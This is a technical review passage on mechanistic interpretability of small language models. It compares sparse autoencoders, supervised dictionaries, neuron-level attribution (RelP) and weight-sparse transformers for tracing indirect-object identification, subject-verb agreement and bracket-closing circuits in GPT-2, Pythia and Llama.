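The reconstruction test replaces the activations of a whole class of heads with their reconstructions and measures how much of the normal logit difference, about 3.3, remains. It also removes the reconstruction and keeps only the average and the error. If the dictionary captures what matters, this should reduce the logit difference as much as mean ablation does. The supervised dictionaries did well in both directions.

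The control test edits one variable. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Mike", the researchers subtract one direction and add the other:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mike}}$$

An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as it does when the researchers patch in the real activation from a prompt with "Mike". Supervised edits of IO and Pos succeeded more than 80% of the time. The results for S were less informative, because the model often predicted the same token without any edit.

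Researchers don't know in advance which SAE features mean "Mary", so for each prompt they searched for a few features to remove and add that would bring the activation closest to the real one. They also measured how much of the activation the edit replaced, because otherwise a dictionary with one feature for every combination of names and order would pass easily, even though swapping its only active feature would overwrite all three variables at once.

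The label test compares when a feature fires with when a simple description is true. Precision is the share of the feature's active prompts that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting prompts on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For example, if a feature fires on 90 of the 100 prompts with the answer "Mary" and on 30 other prompts, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score is 0.82. Makelov and colleagues mostly used an F1 score of 0.8 as the threshold for a clear label. The possible descriptions included single names, names in a particular position, groups of names, and the gender usually associated with a name.

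### How the SAEs scored

The researchers trained some SAEs only on IOI prompts and others on general web text. Most of the IOI-trained SAEs preserved over 80% of the logit difference, measured against mean ablation, with fewer than 25 active features. Reconstructions from the web-text SAEs were notably worse.

In the 2024 tests, the IOI-trained and web-text SAEs both gave less control than the supervised dictionary. The IOI-trained SAEs could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO, but they had to change more features than the dictionary did. The web-text SAEs often had to change 32 or more, and some of these edits replaced almost the entire activation. Overall, the web-text SAEs did about as well as IOI-trained SAEs with fixed, random feature directions.

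For the conference version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) trained newer types of SAE on IOI prompts and took more care to select SAEs suited to controlling the model. The best were top-k SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of features active at a time. Exchanging two features in these SAEs controlled the model about as well as the supervised edits. Choosing the features by their labels worked less well than searching for the best ones.

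The improvement depended partly on knowing the task. The researchers trained the top-k SAEs only on IOI prompts and allowed them three active features, the same number as in the supervised dictionary. An experiment on a small model trained on children's stories suggests that a better SAE design alone is not enough. The prompt is a story about a child who loves an animal and a sport. It ends with "really loved both", and the model can continue with either word by induction. Supervised edits changed the model's preferred animal to the intended one 73% of the time, close to the 77% for patching in real activations. Edits that exchanged up to eight features in top-k SAEs trained on the general story data did not match the supervised edits.

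This matters for the earlier IOI findings because neither Ge and colleagues nor Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on IOI prompts. Good labels don't remove the concern, since Makelov and colleagues' web-text SAEs had many clearly labeled features, of much the same types as those in the IOI-trained SAEs, yet gave poor control. A feature can therefore track a variable closely without giving effective control over it.

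### Split features and missing names

Pos has only two values, so two directions are enough to represent it. But in the queries of name-mover head 10.0, the IOI-trained SAEs consistently split Pos into many features, often ten or more. Each feature fired on a small group of prompts with the same name order, and the groups barely overlapped. The researchers could not find any meaning that distinguished the groups.

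This is feature splitting, where an SAE represents one concept with several features. SAEs with different starting points or training prompts split Pos more similarly than chance would predict, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain the splitting.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data consisting of two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. An SAE with 1,000 features achieved a lower training loss than the natural description, one feature per cloud, at every sparsity penalty they tried. This is probably because extra features can capture some of the scatter around each cloud's center. An SAE may therefore split a variable into several features because this lowers its training loss, even if the model treats the variable as a single fact. Ten features for name order in an IOI study don't necessarily correspond to separate signals in the model.

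SAEs can also miss a variable that the model uses. The queries of head 10.0 contain both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found features for up to 85% of the correct names but no more than about 10% of the repeated ones, even with the F1 threshold lowered to 0.5. The directions for the correct names are slightly longer than those for the repeated names, and when the researchers shrank them, more features for repeated names appeared. So the absence of a feature for a variable is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

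### Details that the head circuit lacked

The labels mostly matched the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. Duplicate-token heads had features for the repeated name, induction heads had features for name order, and name-mover outputs had features for the correct name.

The duplicate-token heads in layer 0 carried almost only the repeated name, while the one in layer 3 also carried positional information. S-inhibition head 7.3 was the only head with many features for gender. In the name-movers, the values mostly contained names, while the keys contained positions and combinations of position and name. This fits their known roles, since keys help determine where a head attends and values determine what it copies. These feature labels add detail to the circuit, but they describe when features fire, and the researchers did not test each one with an intervention.

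Makelov and colleagues used the supervised dictionary to split head 10.0's attention scores into pairs of directions. Surprisingly, they found that the correct name in the query lowered attention to that same name. The head also lowers attention to the repeated name, so it relies on Pos to tell the two apart. The correct name reaches head 10.0's query because name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 have already copied it to the final token. Those two heads don't show the same effect.

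Wang and colleagues had not described this connection between name-movers, so it may be a small new step in the mechanism. Averages over labelled prompts were enough to find it without an SAE, once the researchers knew which variables to average over.

### Using SAE codes to find heads

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) tested whether an SAE could recover the circuit of attention heads. The method needs both ordinary IOI prompts and control prompts such as "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Andrej gave the model to", where no name repeats and neither of the first two names is clearly the right completion.

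1. Average each head's output over all the tokens in a prompt.
2. Train one SAE with 200 features on the averages from ten prompts, half of them controls.
3. For each head and prompt, keep only the number of the strongest feature, called a code.
4. Score each head by the share of its codes that appear only on IOI prompts, and keep the heads above a threshold.

For example, if a head produces codes 4, 9 and 17 on IOI prompts and codes 4 and 22 on controls, two of its four codes are unique to IOI, which gives a score of 0.5. The whole process took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small.

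O'Neill and Bui report better precision and recall than three earlier automated methods. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a random head from the known circuit scores higher than a random head outside it. The circuit they then evaluated had 40 heads, while the known circuit has 26, so at least 14 were extras and precision was at most 65%. The 40 heads included both negative name-movers, which an earlier method had found only by including many irrelevant heads.

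To measure the logit difference, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its activation from a prompt with the subject's name swapped.

| Heads left intact | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.55 |
| 26 in the known circuit | 4.11 |
| 40 found with SAE codes | 3.62 |
| 40 random heads | About −2 |
| None | −3.55 |

The 40 heads preserve the model's performance, but so do the 26. In this test the 26 scored higher than the full model, although they scored lower than it in Wang and colleagues' own test.

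With only ten prompts, the SAE identified the circuit better than simply measuring how much each head's average output differed between IOI prompts and controls. With about 500 prompts, this simpler method reached an AUC of 0.80–0.85.

The design can't reveal a new signal, because its output is a list of heads. The design also leaves out the MLP blocks, and averaging over tokens removes information about where in the sentence a head acts. The codes have no labels, and only the number of distinct codes affects the score. The list is graded against the known circuit, so a head that Wang and colleagues had missed would count as an error.

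### Predicting failure from features

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (May 2026) looked for features that distinguish the prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong from those it gets right. They ran 300 IOI prompts and recorded the activations of all 24,576 features of an SAE on the residual stream entering layer 8, averaged over the last three tokens. The model completed 79.7% correctly.

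The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". Its average strength was 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. It fired almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

One possible explanation was that the model confused house keys with encryption keys, which disrupted its choice of name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this by removing the feature at every token of the 45 prompts. Accuracy should have risen if the explanation were right, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. This feature alone does not explain the failures, though the cause could still involve several features or an earlier layer.

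They also trained simple classifiers to predict failure from different inputs. Here, AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random failed prompt above a random successful one.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Top SAE feature | 0.839 |
| Top 100 SAE features | 0.927 |
| All SAE features | 0.933 |
| Raw residual stream | 0.929 |

The SAE made the signal easier to name but barely improved the predictions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five random sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one set. Without the "keys" prompts, the number of features significantly associated with success or failure fell from 146 to 5.

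The audit found a weakness in the model's behavior, but no feature that revealed a cause missing from the head circuit. The weakness may not involve the circuit at all, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any word other than the right name as a failure, and "gave the keys to" could continue with "the", as in "the keys to the car". In Makelov and colleagues' data, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one on about 99% of prompts, but the right name was its top prediction on only about 91%. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it expects a name. Measuring the logit difference between the two names on the 45 "keys" prompts would show whether the model chose the wrong person or preferred another kind of word.

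### Breaking up attention without an SAE

Researchers can also look for a head's signals in its weights. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's query–key matrix into pairs of directions. A head's attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ is then

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

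where $u_k$ is a direction at the current token, $v_k$ is its partner at the earlier token, and $\sigma_k$ is a fixed weight. A pair contributes a lot only if both tokens have a large component along their respective directions. Unlike an SAE's features, these directions need no additional training.

The pairs are not always guaranteed to match the model's features. To see when they would, the researchers trained a toy model whose features they could observe directly. The directions lined up with the features the head needed. The researchers also proved that the match should be exact for a single pair of features if all the features are spread evenly through the space. When they made the spread about as uneven as in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

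For heads in Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to the IOI task, one to four of the 64 pairs of directions in each head were usually enough to account for the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. This number fell during training, as one would expect if the heads had learned to use a few particular signals. The biggest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest weights, so the low number was not just a result of a few pairs having large weights. The pattern also disappeared when the directions were randomly rotated and the weights were kept the same. In GPT-2 small, a few pairs were again enough for most heads.

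These results support the idea that attention in the name task depends on a few signals, but the study did not identify them. A few pairs could encode name order, the words around the names, or something else. Franco, Rohr and colleagues used a similar decomposition to find the parallel-pair signal in GPT-2 small, but their circuits for Pythia-160M looked different, so we can't assume that the pairs in Pythia carry the same signal. One could check by computing a supervised Pos direction in Pythia and measuring how much of it lies along the pairs that account for each head's attention.

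### What three known variables can miss

All of Makelov and colleagues' prompts join the names with "and", so the first name is always the one before "and". A feature for a repeated name that came before "and" could therefore get a perfect F1 score as a feature for Pos, and swapping it would count as a successful edit of Pos. The tests would show that the feature matters, but not that it depends on "and", which Kissane and colleagues found by changing the word.

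A feature for something unrelated to the three variables would match none of the available descriptions, so it would look uninterpretable. The control test couldn't reveal its role either, because the target prompts differ from the originals only in their names and name order.

Known variables are more useful for estimating how much is left to explain. Removing the supervised reconstruction from the heads' activations did about as much damage as mean ablation, so on these prompts the activations contain little else that affects the choice between the names. New findings are more likely to concern what Pos consists of, prompts that vary in other ways, or the MLP blocks, which these tests did not cover.

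Researchers could extend the benchmark by adding the linking word as a fourth variable and varying it independently of the names and their order. If the supervised dictionary's directions for that word affected the answer, this would confirm the role of "and" without an SAE.

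## The same behaviours traced with neurons, heads and sparse weights

The role of "and" in the name task holds up without an SAE, but researchers found the relay at "that", the marking of plural nouns and the tally of open brackets mainly through SAE or transcoder features. Other studies have since traced agreement through a model's own neurons and heads, and brackets in a model with so few nonzero weights that researchers could read the connections directly.

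### Neurons before and after the output matrix

An MLP block ends with a matrix that maps its neurons back to the size of the residual stream. Researchers can count units before this matrix, as neurons, or after it, as coordinates of the block's output. Marks and colleagues counted output coordinates when they reported about 1,500 "neurons" for Pythia-70M.

The vector each neuron adds to the output is usually nonzero in every coordinate. Suppose a neuron in Pythia-70M responds to plural subjects. The output matrix spreads its signal from that single unit across up to 512 coordinates, where it is mixed with contributions from all the other neurons.

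In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of output coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four sentence types as Marks and colleagues. They ranked units by integrated gradients on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-ranked ones, mean-ablated the rest, and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs. At similar faithfulness and completeness, the neuron circuits were about a hundred times smaller. Results were similar in two Gemma-2 models.

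The two kinds of circuit also cover different parts of the model. The most influential output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the most influential neurons came from many layers. A circuit of output coordinates therefore mainly shows the end of the computation, and could easily leave out how the model determines whether the subject is singular or plural.

### How RelP scores a neuron

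With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the attribution method. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the ten slopes of integrated gradients with one modified slope:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \rho_a \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\rho_a$ is the slope of the metric with respect to activation $a$, calculated with some parts of the model held constant. These include the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream before each block, as in Ge and colleagues' linear graph. RelP also treats part of each neuron's nonlinear activation function as constant.

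Llama's activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. For an input of 2, $\sigma$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The function's slope at this point is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. Treating $\sigma$ as a constant makes the slope 0.88, so the credit assigned to the input is 1.76, the same as the output.

Llama's MLP blocks also multiply pairs of signals together, and multiplying slope by input would count each product twice. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but each signal is credited with 12. RelP halves the slope here, so each signal gets 6.

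*RelP* compares its method's estimates with actual patching results on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons that reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. They tested the circuits on the original model, so the scores don't depend on the parts that RelP holds constant. However, the circuits contain only MLP neurons and leave the attention heads working as usual, so they don't explain how information about whether the subject is singular or plural moves from one token to another.

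RelP also leaves out a neuron's effect on where a head attends, because it holds the attention weights constant. Marks and colleagues proposed that their boundary features at "that" have this effect, so a RelP ranking could miss neurons that play the same role.

### Why Pythia-70M still showed the gap

*RelP* also tests subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where it still finds the earlier gap between features and neurons. This is probably because the experiment used Marks and colleagues' set-up, including their definition of neurons as output coordinates. RelP can rank these coordinates better, but it can't concentrate a signal spread across hundreds of them into a few.

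The models' MLP blocks also differ. Arora and colleagues suggest that the multiplication step in newer blocks, which Pythia's lack, may help a model concentrate its signals in fewer neurons. But the step can't be essential, because Yao and colleagues found that about 31 neurons at the subject gave at least half of the full effect in Pythia-1B.

The figure of 1,500 is therefore weak evidence that researchers need an SAE to find a small agreement circuit. Repeating the Pythia-70M comparison with neurons from inside the MLP blocks would show how much of the gap remains.

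### Number neurons at the subject and the preposition

A small circuit could still work differently from the one SAE features suggest. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", using automatically written labels and the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. The top neurons were at the subject, the preposition after it, and the last token before the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found their SAE features at the same three places in Pythia-70M.

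Two of the strongest neurons at the subject also appear near the top of the list for the preposition.

| Neuron in Llama 3.1 8B | Responds to | Score at "secretaries" | Score at "near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, neuron 12056 | Plural subjects in English (negative activation) | 0.151 | 0.037 |
| Layer 17, neuron 4140 | Plural nouns in several languages | 0.112 | 0.039 |

This is good evidence that the relay is not a product of one dictionary or of very small models. It also supports the view that the token after the subject holds a record of the subject's number, since the same neurons matter at both tokens. At the last token, the important neurons are in late layers and mostly concern the verb. One of them activates before forms of "be" in several languages.

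The neurons are not much easier to label than features. The automatic label for the positive side of neuron 12056 mentions the Portuguese word "podem", and the researchers saw its connection with English plural subjects only when they read the examples. They did not publish a similar analysis for relative clauses or intervene on these neurons separately.

The connections are even harder to interpret. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. This supports the general intermediate steps, but doesn't provide a circuit diagram simple enough for someone to trace from "secretaries" to "have".

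### One head and 18 neurons in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues were looking for a circuit small enough to follow. Their main sentences have the form "The guard near the doctors", each with a partner in which only the number of the subject changes. They measured $G$, the log probability of the original sentence's correct verb minus that of the other form, and calculated two scores:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{partner}}}$$

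They tested necessity by mean-ablating the circuit, and sufficiency by giving the circuit its values from the partner sentence without intervening on the rest of the model.

The final circuit has three stages:

1. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns.
2. Head 7 in layer 13 copies the number to the last token.
3. Eight neurons at the last token, in layers 14 and 15, change the scores of the verb forms.

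Ablating the whole circuit reduced $G$ from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping the circuit changed $G$ to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the partner sentence, a sufficiency of 83%. The head accounts for much of both effects. Without any of the neurons, its necessity is 67% and its sufficiency is 68%.

Five of the eight neurons at the last token work against the correct verb. Ablating all five raised $G$ by about 25%, so they resemble the negative name-mover heads in the IOI circuit.

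#### Transfer to relative clauses

The researchers found the circuit using prepositional phrases and then tested it on other sentences.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject's action | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
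| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

They also moved the circuit's activations between sentence types. Activations from relative-clause sentences had a sufficiency of 95–97% in sentences with a prepositional phrase, while the reverse swap gave 72–78%. Marks and colleagues had found that the feature circuits for these constructions mostly overlap. The swaps show that the signals are also largely interchangeable, which overlap alone can't establish.

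In the relative-clause test, the noun inside the clause was always singular, so the test left out sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in the clause, such as "The guard that the doctors liked". This probably made the test easier, because at the end of training Pythia-1B's errors on prepositional phrases all came from sentences where the two nouns differed in number.

#### One direction inside the head

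The head's output before its final projection has 256 coordinates. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction in this space that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. The method trains a direction so that swapping the output's value along it between two prompts also swaps the model's answer. The direction they found had a necessity and sufficiency of about 71%, slightly above the scores for the whole head. Ablating or swapping the rest of the head's output had almost no effect.

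A direction trained to change the answer could work even if the model doesn't normally use it. The ablation makes this unlikely, because removing the normal variation along the direction did about as much damage as removing all of the head's normal variation. The result also agrees with the number direction that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in a head of Gemma 2B.

### Plural nouns have a mark without an SAE

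The plural marking that Solinsky and Pakhomov found could have come partly from the baseline of their SAEs. Neurons don't have this problem because their activation function gives them a natural "off" value near zero.

Yao and colleagues measured their ten subject neurons on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 words that aren't nouns. Each neuron's activation averaged between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns, between −0.12 and −0.08 on singular nouns, and close to zero on the other words. They found the candidates by ranking MLP neurons at the subject, so a strong detector of singular nouns should have appeared if one existed.

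The asymmetry disappears at the last token, where one neuron is active only after plural subjects (average activation 2.88) and another only after singular ones (1.67). Pythia-70M's features changed similarly after the noun, and separate signals for singular and plural subjects were already present at "that". The two Pythia models are closely related, so their similar results are better evidence about the method than about language models in general.

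### Choices by hand and a failure with adverbs

The circuit depends on several decisions by the researchers. They combined high-ranking neurons with a few picked by hand to get 21 candidates, then removed three that made little difference. They left out neurons at the preposition and a weaker second head, although both carry some of the signal. They describe the result as a sparse account of one route, not the complete mechanism.

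Some of these choices probably mattered little. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients, so the hand-picked ones would also have been strong candidates in an automatic search.

A more important omission is the MLP block in layer 0. Ablating it at the subject raised the model's loss by 0.82 nats, while ablating the block in layer 5 had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that layer 0 constructs the number signal and that their ten neurons only maintain and strengthen it. In Pythia-70M, one of the main plural features also came from layer 0. The 18-neuron circuit may therefore begin after the model has identified the noun as plural.

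The circuit also works poorly when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model still prefers the right verb by about as much as before, but the circuit's sufficiency falls to 42%, so the model must be relying at least partly on something outside the circuit. Sufficiency stays between 81% and 88% when the added text is adjectives, a longer phrase or an opening such as "At the office". Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last token may work only when the verb comes right after a noun phrase.

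### The route changes while the behavior stays the same

Yao and colleagues repeated their analysis at different points in training. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it got both members of a pair right 99% of the time. Its accuracy was 95% at the end of training, but by then a different head was mainly responsible for agreement.

| Training step | Leading head | Lower of its necessity and sufficiency | Subject neurons needed for half the effect |
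|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Layer 15, head 7 | 49% | 555 |
| 8,000 | Layer 15, head 7 | 43% | 42 |
| 18,000 | Layer 13, head 7 | 41% | 21 |
| 143,000 | Layer 13, head 7 | 67% | 31 |

Many of the important neurons stayed the same but shifted from one head to the other. The leading head changed during training in six of ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M, which differed in their random starting points. The number of important neurons usually fell, though two versions with training problems behaved differently.

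The relay also developed late. At step 2,000, the leading head got the number almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, a new leading head also got it from the preposition. Its connection to the preposition scored 0.18, up from 0.04 at step 18,000, and its connection to the subject scored 0.38. Researchers who studied only an early version of Pythia-1B would have found the direct route and little sign of a relay.

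This result is the clearest evidence for the relay in a Pythia model, and it uses no dictionary. It also means that the small circuit's 83% sufficiency measures more than the direct route, because swapping the head's output also swaps whatever the head copied from the preposition.

Two studies could therefore find different agreement circuits in equally accurate models without either being wrong. A mismatch in head or neuron numbers is weak evidence that the models use different steps.

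### Brackets in a model with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next step, so researchers use attributions to decide which connections matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

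One of their tasks was to close a list with "]" if it was flat or "]]" if it was nested. They used a pruning method to find a small set of units that could do this with the rest of the model mean-ablated, then simplified the result by hand. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding of "[" activates three coordinates of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these into one signal and averages it over all the tokens so far. It writes the average to another coordinate, which represents the depth of the list.
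3. A head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no decision. If the depth is high enough, it promotes "]]".

In simplified form, the depth signal at token $i$ is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} b_j$$

where $b_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has a depth of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list has only 0.05, and the model would wrongly treat it as flat.

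The researchers confirmed this weakness in the unpruned model by producing two errors they had predicted from the circuit. Long nested lists made the model predict "]", and its errors followed the strength of the depth signal. An unmatched "[" in a comment before a flat list made it predict "]]".

#### Comparison with the in-bracket features

Ge and colleagues' in-bracket features in GPT-2 small also came from an early attention head that produced a graded signal for depth, though there are several differences.

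| | In-bracket features in GPT-2 small | Circuit in the sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the early head attends | Opening and closing brackets | All tokens equally |
| Effect of an opening bracket | Strengthens the signal | Strengthens the signal |
| Effect of a closing bracket | Weakens the signal | Not part of the circuit |
| What makes the signal fade | Distance from the bracket | Length of the text |
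| Step from depth to closing bracket | Not traced | A second head applies a cutoff |

So an attention head that measures depth appears without a dictionary, but the subtraction of closing brackets does not. The sparse model may not have needed that subtraction for this task.

The sparse circuit covers the step from depth to closing bracket, which was missing from the GPT-2 small analysis. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses the same kind of cutoff. The only direct evidence about ordinary models is that similarly capable ones trained on the same kind of code also fail on long lists. Either mechanism in the table could cause this failure. Moving the opening bracket further back while keeping the text the same length would distinguish them, because it should weaken GPT-2's signal but not one computed as an even average.

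The simplified circuit has only 6 channels, but these have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 connections, and rescaled two activations to compensate for omitting parts they judged redundant. They tested one of these parts, a layer that strengthens the depth signal, by replacing its output with a multiple of the earlier signal. The model's loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the output. The published diagram is therefore a reasonable summary of the mechanism, but it omits some parts the model uses.

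#### One head that attends to both signs

A related circuit in another sparse model closes strings with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP block produces one signal that marks an opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first signal to attend to the opening quote and copies the second.

Ge and colleagues described a similar arrangement for opening and closing brackets. The quote circuit performs a different task, but it shows that a model can learn this arrangement without an SAE to separate the signals.

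The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quote. They did not report the same experiment for list depth, which would test more directly whether ordinary models count brackets this way.

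### Copying through a variable name

The sparse models also contain something close to induction. In one task, a program begins by assigning either "set()" or an empty string to "current". When the name appears again later, the model has to follow it with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the token for the set or string. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it to this copy and retrieves the type. This is the researchers' best reading of a circuit they only partly understood. The two steps are those of an induction circuit, except that the first head attends to recent tokens in general and the second retrieves a type instead of predicting the next word from the earlier text.

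The more general version of this task uses many variable names, but the two prompts in each pair use the same name, so patching between them would miss the step that copies it.

Researchers can also look for copying in the weights of a model not trained to be sparse. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, trained so that only a few are necessary on any given text. They note that earlier work with this type of method had found induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task. In the language model, the attention pieces typically spanned several heads, including the pieces that attend to the previous token, which is the first step of induction. Researchers can therefore find the two-step mechanism without an SAE, but assigning each step to a single head may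 be too simple.
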